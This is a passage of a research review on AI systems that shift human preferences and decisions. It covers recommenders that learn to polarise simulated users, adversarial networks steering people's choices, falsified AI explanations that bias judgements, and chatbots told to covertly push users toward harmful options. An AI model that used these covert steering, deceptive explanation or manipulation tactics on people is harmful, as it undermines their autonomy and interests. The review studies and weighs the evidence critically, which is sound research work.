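Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates moves on before it can benefit, and the next learner to arrive gets the reward instead, so cooperators no longer outscore the others. Context swapping brought failures close to ordinary levels in both tests, although populations of ten with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

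The team then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each time a reader saw an article, readers of that type became more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a visitor would click. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster too. Typically, one type of reader made up almost the whole audience within a few hundred steps.

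Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into this simulation and found only that population-based training increased it. The increase was limited to fairly good recommenders. Among those that predicted less than 60% of clicks correctly, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. The results also held only if readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

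Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in the news service. The researchers think this is because the copies of the audience diverged, so behaviour that suited one no longer suited another. So a remedy that works in a test with two possible moves may fail in a setting only slightly more like a real feed.

### A recommender that polarises its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, objected that these learners did not resemble the most advanced recommenders, and tested reinforcement learning instead. Their simulated service recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and posts from the other two sources with probability 0.1. The system earns one point per click. Its only inputs are how many posts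 it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked.

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The reverse holds for right-wing users, while centrists never change. The rule simplifies findings by Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

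A system might use this rule because it can earn more clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would earn an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the user to the ceiling, those eight would earn 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing posts would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Polarising the user would still earn slightly more clicks than showing only left-wing posts if it took sixteen right-wing posts.

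Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with a basic form of Q-learning, because it provably converges on the best strategy, unlike the versions with deep neural networks that are more practical at industrial scale. They then ran it 10,000 times with each of five users. With left-wing users, it typically went through three stages:

1. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had.
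2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It went through the same stages with partisan users who were not in its training, including one who clicked left-wing posts with probability 0.5 and other posts with probability 0.05.

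This is much stronger evidence of learned influence than drift alone. By the paper's definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The right-wing posts in the second quarter appear to meet that definition. A few of them might help identify the user, but a long run of posts that the user clicks one time in ten is useful only for its effect on later clicks. The centrist user acts as a control. The system could not change that user's preferences, and it recommended what they already liked.

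Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that shows random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. It got about as many clicks as the trained system. For a partisan user, about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so the rule polarises partisans slightly by accident. The researchers find the comparison worrying because every training run produced the polarising strategy, even though a less manipulative one got about as many clicks. But the result also suggests that the trained system gained few extra clicks by polarising users. Basic Q-learning could find a small advantage among three sources, but a real recommender with millions of items and noisy data might not.

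### Short and long horizons compared

In their 2022 study of induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with short and long horizons on the same simulated users. They represented each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose preferences point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle to it, and −1 if they point the opposite way. At each step, the recommender chooses a mix of content and the user picks an item from it, usually one that suits them.

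The user's preferences then shift according to a rule the researchers adapted from an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people tend to adopt preferences that are convenient to have. The simulated users expect future feeds to resemble the current one and drift towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy.

All users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose more consistently around 80 degrees, and more consistently still around 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users in those regions. When users saw random content, they mostly drifted towards the nearer region, around 80 degrees. The long-horizon recommender drove them to the region around 270 degrees, and the short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

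The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. Each row shows the value of the same choices according to different preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
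| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training produced 31% more engagement than short-horizon training, but the items users chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. An item at 270 degrees is worth about −0.77 to a user whose preferences are at 130 degrees, so many users chose things they would have disliked at the start.

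Short-horizon training also changed users considerably. Their choices were worth 5.71 to them at the time but only 1.99 by their initial preferences.

### A penalty for shifting tastes

To penalise unwanted shifts, Carroll and colleagues needed a baseline. Using only the user's initial preferences would penalise every change, including those that happen without a recommender. The researchers therefore added a second baseline, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a user would undergo if they could see all the content and choose freely. Since nobody can observe those changes, the researchers used the preferences that the same user would develop with a random feed.

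In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' interests, though slowly, so a random feed is not a neutral baseline. But it does at least remove strategy from the choice of content.

The penalty is the difference between what the user's choices are worth to them now and what they would be worth under each baseline. Let E be the value by current preferences, I the value by initial preferences, and N the value by natural preferences. Subtracting a third of each difference gives

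E − (E − I)/3 − (E − N)/3 = (E + I + N)/3.

The penalised system is therefore trained to satisfy three versions of the user equally: the current one, the original one, and the one a random feed would have produced.

With the penalty, the long-horizon system's engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, while the value of its users' choices, judged by their initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The penalty helped the short-horizon system less on both baselines, as that system looks only one step ahead and cannot plan to avoid a later shift in preferences.

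Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because the researchers trained the penalised system on the same measures they used to judge it. The result shows that a recommender can keep simulated users close to a chosen baseline and still engage them, but not that the baseline is good for them. The penalty also applies to welcome changes in taste, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise harmless systems.

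The researchers could look up their simulated users' true preferences, but a company could not do this with real users. The team therefore tested whether preferences could be estimated from a company's records. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using a mixture of other recommenders. They trained a neural network on 7,500 of these to infer users' preferences from what the users had seen and chosen, and checked it on the other 2,500. The network did almost as well as an exact calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

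They then trained recommenders on this learned model instead of on the simulated users. The penalty still worked. Judged by their initial preferences, users' choices were worth 5.61 with the penalty and −1.24 without it. But the learned model overestimated how well the unpenalised recommender did, putting the sum of the three measures at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company with such a model could tell which of the two recommenders was worse, but would underestimate the difference.

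### Repeating one item

A recommender may not need to learn much about its users to change their preferences. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) analyse a model in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, by an amount that depends on how strongly they feel. If a system keeps showing one item that a user likes even slightly, the user's preferences converge on that item.

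Suppose a user's liking for the item is a number a between 0 and 1, and s is how strongly each showing moves them. Dean and Morgenstern's proof gives the liking after t showings as

1/a(t)² − 1 = (1/a(0)² − 1) / (1 + s)²ᵗ.

With s at 0.1, a user who starts with a liking of 0.2 reaches 0.47 after ten showings, 0.81 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. The system can therefore get high ratings by repeatedly showing any item the user doesn't dislike, even if it isn't their favourite. The best match still gets higher ratings early on, but its total advantage over any other item the user likes stays below a fixed limit, however long the interaction lasts.

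When many users start with slightly different tastes near the same item, a recommender that gives each of them the closest match gradually removes those differences. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. The recommender does not plan ahead, so shortening its planning horizon would not prevent the collapse.

Their alternative is to draw recommendations at random from several items around the user's original preferences, with probabilities chosen so that the items' pulls on the user balance. They prove that this can keep preferences approximately where they started, assuming that the system knows those preferences, the available items are varied enough, and each recommendation affects people less as time goes on. Repeating the item closest to the user's original taste fails because the user's preferences still move all the way to that item.

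### The rules behind the results

The studies make different assumptions about how people change, for example when a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article. In Krueger and colleagues' news service, the reader becomes more interested in right-wing articles. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, the reader becomes more likely to click left-wing posts. In Dean and Morgenstern's, the reader's tastes move away from the article if the reader dislikes it. If seeing the other side made partisans more moderate, the three-stage strategy would lose clicks, and training would not favour it. Only research on real people can establish which assumption is closest to the truth, and the answer may differ from person to person.

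The researchers also chose conditions that made influence easy to learn. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their experiment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings would have this property. They placed a region of high engagement within reach and gave the recommender six mixes of content to choose from. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users changed within a session of 30 posts, and nothing outside the feed affected them. These results show that a recommender can learn to change users through standard training when the effects are quick and there are few actions to try, but not how often real platforms meet those conditions.

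Lankireddy (2024) extended the models in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysing a recommender that learns about users while their preferences drift towards what it shows. Systems that explored less and relied more on what they had already learned could polarise users. This broadly agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that plenty of random exploration slows the drift.

Language models can now simulate users, but researchers still have to make assumptions about how tastes change. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these simulated users generally give realistic short-term responses but fail to capture fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. Fatigue matters because people who get bored with repetition would resist the convergence that Dean and Morgenstern describe. Zhang and colleagues' simulator adds three changing internal states and calibrates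 its behaviour against records of real interactions, but the researchers still define those states.

Real platforms have started to use longer horizons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for long-term engagement that Pinterest, an image-sharing service, now uses in several parts of its product. Some of those rewards go to recommendations that lead people to use Pinterest for things outside their established interests.

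## Algorithms that find human biases from choice data alone

In the simulations, researchers wrote the rule for how people change, so a recommender could exploit only what that rule contained. A program can instead use records of real choices, without any text about psychology, to learn how people respond. Researchers can then test what it learned on new people.

### Training one network to steer another

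Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs of this kind in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network, the imitator, on records of people doing a task. After each choice the imitator receives the choice and its outcome, updates a running summary of that person's history, and predicts the next choice.
2. They froze the imitator and trained a second network, the steerer, against it by reinforcement learning. The steerer decides what the imitator encounters next and earns a reward when the imitator does what the researchers want.
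3. They put real people in the imitator's place. The imitator kept running in the background on each person's choices, so that the steerer had an up-to-date summary of the person it was dealing with.

The researchers needed the imitator because learning by trial and error takes far more rounds than human volunteers can play. In the first task, they trained candidate steerers for up to 900,000 rounds.

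In that task, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The steerer tries to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it decides whether each square holds a reward. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so it cannot put more rewards on the target. A reward on the square the person doesn't choose is lost, and the person never learns that it was there.

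The researchers trained the imitator, a network with only ten units in its memory layer, on the choices of 484 people. The data came from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). The steerer then played against 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time on average. With equal rewards, they might have been expected to choose it 50% of the time.

The steerer had reached 76.4% against the imitator. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. They also warn that the method has a general weakness, because a steerer can push people into situations that never arose in the imitator's training data, where the imitator predicts poorly.

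### A strategy of timing

The steerer could not change how many rewards each square held, so it could influence people only through the timing of rewards. The researchers worked out its strategy by watching it play against the imitator. In one session, it began by rewarding the target continuously. Once the imitator had settled on the target, the steerer placed rewards on the other square, where they went unseen. It also began to reward the target only now and then, which saved rewards for later without making the imitator choose the target much less often. When the imitator switched to the other square, the steerer briefly rewarded the target more often until the imitator switched back.

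Another simulated person tended to alternate. After trying the other square and finding nothing, this person usually returned to the target on the next turn. The steerer placed a reward on the other square for that turn.

These tactics rely on regularities in human behaviour that a standard model of reward learning does not share. When the researchers used the human-trained steerer against Q-learning, the method behind Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, the target's share was 55.2%. With a steerer trained on Q-learning, the target's share was 73.4% against Q-learning but 58.1% against the human imitator.

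The algorithm probably changed people's beliefs about which square gave more rewards, and there is no sign that anyone came to like a square for its own sake. But the influence was covert and worked by showing people a misleading sample of the rewards.

Human designers have done about as well in the same task. Dan and Loewenstein launched a competition to find out whether quantitative models of choice influence people more effectively than psychological principles do. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem won with an algorithm they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). They based it on the idea that people are attracted to regularity. The algorithm rewarded the target in a predictable sequence, with gaps that gradually lengthened, and broke off the sequence whenever someone tried the other option. People chose the target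 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry in the competition, which had 3,521 participants.

The winning algorithm also placed most of the other option's rewards at moments when people were committed to the target. So a network with no theory of psychology arrived at the same method as a team that started from one. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also measured the effect on people's rewards. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6.

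In other settings, learning from data has worked better than designing by hand. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant that tried to lower the scores of 25 human teams. A version using a model learned from data did significantly more damage than one using a hand-built model of how people think.

### Mistakes and trust

In Dezfouli and colleagues' second task, people press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The rare shape appears on 10% of 350 trials, and people make mistakes because pressing becomes a habit. The steerer could change only the order of the shapes. It received no information about the individual, so it had to find one approach that worked on people in general.

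The researchers trained the imitator on 770 people and tested the steerer on 139 others. These people made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order. The steerer moved the rare shapes towards the end of the session, when people in the training data were more likely to make mistakes. It did not put them all together there, probably because people would then have stayed alert. An increase of 2.2 mistakes is small, but there was very little the steerer could change. The analysis also left out anyone who made 32 or more mistakes, so the figures apply to fairly attentive people.

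The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. Real people played the investor. The program played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

The researchers first recorded 232 people playing against a trustee that returned random amounts. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained one trustee to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 new people. They trained another to make the two players' total earnings equal and tested it on 155 new people.

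The first trustee earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair one. It started with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in an early round, it returned up to 75% to encourage them, and in the last round it returned nothing. The program learned to act like a confidence trickster using only data on investments and repayments.

The fair trustee used the same knowledge of investors to equalize the players' earnings. When someone invested 10 units, it returned around 30% of the 30 units it received, which left each player with about 20 for the round. When someone invested fewer than 5, no repayment could make the round equal. Early in the game, the trustee responded to such low investments with high repayments, which built trust and made equal earnings possible later. The gap between the players' total earnings was significantly smaller than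 with the other two trustees.

### Where the aim came from

In the first two tasks, the researchers rewarded the steerer directly for getting people to choose the target or make mistakes. The results show that a program can find a technique for influencing people when someone has given it that aim, but they are not evidence that it would acquire the aim by itself.

The trust game comes somewhat closer to the example of a video service that optimizes only for watch time. The first trustee was rewarded only for the money it kept, and it learned to build trust because trusting investors sent more. But the researchers had it practise on simulated human investors, in a game where it could earn nothing unless someone invested. A recommender can raise its score in other ways, such as matching people's existing tastes more closely, so it may never need to learn to influence people like this.

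### Relearning the psychology of risk

The steerers' tactics work in particular games, whereas framing relies on more general regularities in how people weigh gains, losses and chances. Psychologists and economists spent decades identifying these regularities with small sets of carefully chosen questions. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's decisions on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset, and tested whether networks could learn the regularities from those decisions.

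Peterson and colleagues started with the structure of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. The theory assumes that a person assigns a value, called a utility, to each possible payoff, multiplies it by the payoff's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the gamble with the highest total. Economists had proposed various formulas for how utility depends on money, but Peterson and colleagues let a network learn the curve from the data. It learned that each additional dollar adds less value than the one before and that people treat gains and losses differently, as theorists had suggested. The learned curve predicted choices better than any of the economists' formulas, and the network could learn it from a quarter of the data.

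The researchers then removed the restrictions step by step. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose in problems it had not seen in training.

| What the network could learn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The value of each payoff | 81.41% |
| The value of each payoff and the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Any relationship between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |
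| A mixture of two value curves and two probability curves | 84.15% |

The model in the second row gave too much weight to events of low to medium probability, a bias known from earlier research. One of the mixture model's two value curves, learned from choices alone, showed loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman's theory of choice predicts this pattern.

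Most of these networks had some psychology built in, because the researchers had fixed how values and probabilities combine. The exception is the unrestricted network in the third row, which predicted best, largely because a gamble's appeal depends on the alternatives offered with it. Anyone who controls the alternatives can therefore make an option more or less attractive without changing the option itself.

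The networks also needed a lot of data. With amounts typical of earlier experiments, models designed by people tended to predict better.

### Searching a network for inconsistent choices

A network that predicts choices well must contain information about human biases, but nobody can read that information off its thousands of parameters. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) developed a way to extract it. They trained a small network on 8,831 of Peterson and colleagues' problems to predict what share of people would choose each lottery. They then searched for anomalies, which are sets of predicted choices that expected utility theory cannot explain, whatever utilities a person has.

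One search method uses two competing programs. The first proposes lotteries, and the second looks for utilities that would explain the network's predicted choices. The first scores when the second can't find any. Another method starts with a random pair of lotteries and gradually changes the probabilities in ways that shouldn't affect the choice under expected utility theory but do change the network's prediction. The researchers gave the programs the theory to be refuted, but no information about how people depart from it.

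They first tried the methods on a simulated person whose choices followed prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of risky choice, with settings estimated from earlier experiments. Because researchers had studied that theory for decades, Mullainathan and Rambachan could check whether the search found anomalies that were already known. One result, with amounts and probabilities rounded, was this pair of choices:

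| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $6.71 for certain | 87% chance of $8.64, 13% chance of $5.72 |
| Second choice | 89% chance of $6.71, 11% chance of $6.44 | 66% chance of $8.64, 34% chance of $5.72 |

The simulated person took the safer lottery in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No set of utilities is consistent with both choices. Let $5.72 have a utility of 0, $8.64 a utility of 1, and $6.71 a utility of v. The riskier lottery in the first choice is then worth 0.87, so v must be above 0.87 for someone who prefers the certain $6.71. In the second choice, the safer lottery is worth at least 0.89 × v, which is more than 0.77, while the riskier lottery is worth only 0.66, so the person should take the safer lottery again.

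The simulated person switches because losing certainty has an outsized effect. Going from no chance of the lower payoff to an 11% chance feels like a bigger change than going from 13% to 34%, even though the lower payoff in the safer lottery is only 27 cents less. A seller who knew this could make a safe product more attractive by removing a small remaining risk, or make a risky one more attractive by making the alternative slightly uncertain.

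The example is in the same family as the common ratio effect, one of the best-known violations of expected utility theory. People who show this effect prefer a certain prize to a larger one that is only likely, but switch to the larger one when the chances of both are reduced in the same proportion.

The search found 881 anomalies among lotteries with two payoffs when the researchers applied it to the network trained on real choices. Of these, 36 belonged to the same family as the common ratio effect, and 92 belonged to two types that the researchers had not found in earlier literature. In the other 753, the network predicted that people would choose a lottery that was plainly worse than the alternative. Such choices are common in the dataset, and some may reflect careless answers from online workers.

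Some of the network's predictions look doubtful. For example, it predicted that people would probably take $4.63 for certain over a lottery that paid $4.30 with a 15% chance, $6.17 with a 61% chance and $8.51 with a 24% chance. They would be giving up an average of about $1.80 to avoid a 15% chance of getting 33 cents less. An anomaly in a network's predictions might be an error in the network, so researchers have to test it on people.

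Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 anomalies on 1,047 people, who could win money based on their choices. Average violation rates ranged from about 6% to 15% across the types of anomaly. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the rate was clearly above zero for 48 of the 60 anomalies. For comparison, studies with real payments find that roughly 8% to 16% of people show the classic violations.

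Most people did not reverse their choices, and some of those who did may have made a mistake. The researchers calculated how often people would have to pick the wrong lottery by accident to produce these results. For lotteries with two payoffs, the typical rate was between 4.5% and 13.7%, depending on the type of anomaly. Rates at the lower end of that range are plausible, but a few anomalies would require people to make mistakes nearly 20% of the time. The search probably found some real biases that earlier researchers had missed, but these biases affect a minority of people.

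### Whether a program could rediscover framing

None of these systems has rediscovered framing, the effect of wording on choices. They could not have done so from the lottery data, which present payoffs and probabilities in a standard format with no variation in wording.

Peterson and colleagues' networks learned how people value gains and losses, which is part of what makes framing work. But they had no way to learn that a change of wording can make the same outcome look like a gain or a loss.

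A language model can easily supply that missing link, but only because it has read about it. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) reports training a language model to explain choices from the same collection of lotteries. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly named "framing" as one of the mechanisms. Since the prompts described the lotteries in one fixed format, the model almost certainly took the idea from its earlier training on human text.

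*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) is the closest test with real people, and it changes how an AI system explains its advice. Participants made judgements such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each person saw the facts of the case, the AI's recommendation, and numbers showing how much each fact had supposedly contributed to that recommendation. Li and Yin trained a network to predict people's decisions, using the responses of 272 people across four such tasks. They then started from random numbers and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted, with the only restriction being that the numbers had to support the original recommendation overall.

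In one experiment, Li and Yin tried to bias people against particular groups, such as by making them more likely to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They adjusted the numbers in the AI system's explanations but kept the facts and recommendations the same as for people who saw standard explanations. In three of the four tasks, the adjusted numbers made people's decisions significantly less fair by at least one measure, and the fourth result was borderline. People rated the adjusted explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to help people decide when to trust the AI system, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

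So a program can learn from people's responses how to present a fixed case to change their decisions without their noticing. But the adjusted numbers were a false account of how the AI system had reached its recommendation, whereas both descriptions in the disease problem are true. Li and Yin's program also had no control over wording, and the researchers again chose the goal.

There appears to be no published experiment in which a program not trained on human text could vary the wording of fixed options and learned only from people's choices. Software that selects headlines by clicks comes close, but a person or a language model has usually written the headlines it selects from.

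Part of the difficulty is that a program trained without human text would have to learn to write readable sentences before it could learn which ones influence people. A program that already writes well has almost certainly read about framing. Researchers could avoid this problem by letting a program decide only which true figures to display. In the disease problem, it could show the number of people saved, the number who die, or both, and it would earn a reward whenever someone chose the sure option. If it learned to show only the number saved, it would have found the framing effect without having read about it.

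## Chatbots given a goal but no instructions on how to persuade

*EvoEmo* (2025), a study of chatbots that haggle over prices, argues that a language model optimised for a goal doesn't have to invent manipulation, because its training data already includes writing about framing, flattery and guilt trips. The model only has to learn when to use phrases like "limited time offer". Researchers can still test whether a model uses such techniques when it is given a goal but not told how to achieve it.

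As with the steerers, researchers chose the goal in the experiments where chatbots talked with people. The results therefore show how well chatbots can persuade, but not whether they would adopt that goal on their own.

### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people each make three hypothetical decisions with help from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. The researchers wrote four options for each decision, one meant to be the best and three meant to be harmful in some way. For example, the tracker the chatbot secretly favoured was available only by pre-order from the maker's website, and nobody had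 reviewed it.

Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three agents:

- The neutral agent had instructions to help the user find the most suitable option.
- The hidden-goal agent had instructions to steer the user subtly away from the best option while appearing neutral. Its prompt offered 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the best. These points were only words in the prompt, and no training took place.
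- The agent with tactics had the same goal and points. It also had a list of eleven psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency, and had to choose one for each reply after analysing the user's vulnerabilities.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
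| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal raised the rate of switching to harmful options by 33 percentage points in financial decisions and by about 30 in emotional ones. Some people who switched had initially preferred a different harmful option, so not all of them gave up a good choice.

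The list of tactics did not raise these rates. But each agent talked to only about 40 people per type of decision, so the study could have missed a benefit of ten points. The ratings were mixed. In financial decisions, the best option's rating fell more with the list than without it, while in emotional decisions the harmful option's rating rose less. None of the differences between the two manipulative agents' final ratings was statistically significant.

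Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough for a chatbot to influence people, even without sophisticated tactics. A simpler explanation is that people tend to follow an adviser who seems neutral, especially about unbranded products they will never have to pay for. The study did not test a chatbot that openly recommended the bad tracker, which might have been just as effective.

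### The techniques a model picks for itself

Sabour and colleagues reported tactics only for the agent with the list, which had to name its tactic in every reply, and not for the hidden-goal agent. In financial decisions, 30% of the listed-tactics agent's replies linked the harmful option with pleasant feelings, 23% drew attention away from drawbacks, and 16% presented a drawback as a benefit, for instance by calling a higher price an investment in yourself. That last tactic is close to framing, but the list described it and gave an example. The agent used guilt in only 2% of replies in financial decisions and 5% in emotional ones.

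Akbulut and colleagues provide better evidence on unprompted tactics. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the conversations about public policy, they used another language model to check each reply for eight manipulative cues. When the model had only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive, 8.8% of its replies contained at least one cue. When it was told to use such cues, 30.3% did. Appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt were the most common in both conditions. The eight cues did not include flattery or pleasant associations, so the study can't show how often the model used them.

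Using more cues did not reliably make the model more influential. On public policy, the versions with and without instructions to use cues both changed more minds than a set of information cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. In finance, the version with the instructions was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. In health, only that version got more people to change sides than the cards did.

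Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary advice. They simulated 6,000 conversations between five language models and a program playing the user, starting from questions posted on Reddit. With minimal instructions, the models used framing in 34.3% of their turns, compared with about 5% of popular human replies to the same posts. When prompted to be as persuasive as possible, they used it in just over half of their turns, an increase of 18.4 percentage points.

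The rise suggests that models use more framing when their goal is to persuade. The 34.3% is harder to interpret because the checklist was so broad. It also counted logical argument and encouragement as persuasive techniques, and under it all but 3 of 7,657 turns contained at least one technique. Any answer has to emphasise something, and the label does not show that the emphasis served an aim or would have changed a reader's mind.

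### How far one conversation moves people

How much a system could gain by persuading people depends on how far it can shift their views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

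| Persuader | Increase in agreement over the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations.

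The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

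This result shows that a chatbot can be highly persuasive without guilt or flattery. However, the researchers had instructed it to persuade by providing information, so we don't know which method it would use without that instruction. Much of its influence may be ordinary rational persuasion, although false claims that people fail to spot fit the definition of manipulation better.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

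Most of the effect on attitudes had faded five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 participants who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

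### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Few people outside an experiment spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group used an unmodified chatbot, and another used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

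The chatbot's hidden instructions were to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation, if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes. The researchers measured opinion with three questions on five-point scales. They also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour, and neutral answers as votes against.

| | Covert remarks over eight weeks | One open conversation |
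|---|---|---|
| Shift on the three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in the hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so both shifts on the three questions are much smaller than the ordinary differences between people. The covert effect on those questions was barely statistically significant, and the effect on the vote was not statistically significant.

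One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. This can't explain the whole gap between the covert and open conversations. Adjusting for the people who never received a covert argument doubles the estimate to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The effect was also no larger among people whose earlier conversations suggested that the topic would come up often, although they received more than twice as many covert arguments as the people for whom it seemed least likely to come up.

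The remarks were also short. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion grows with the number of claims.

### What the contrast implies for slow change

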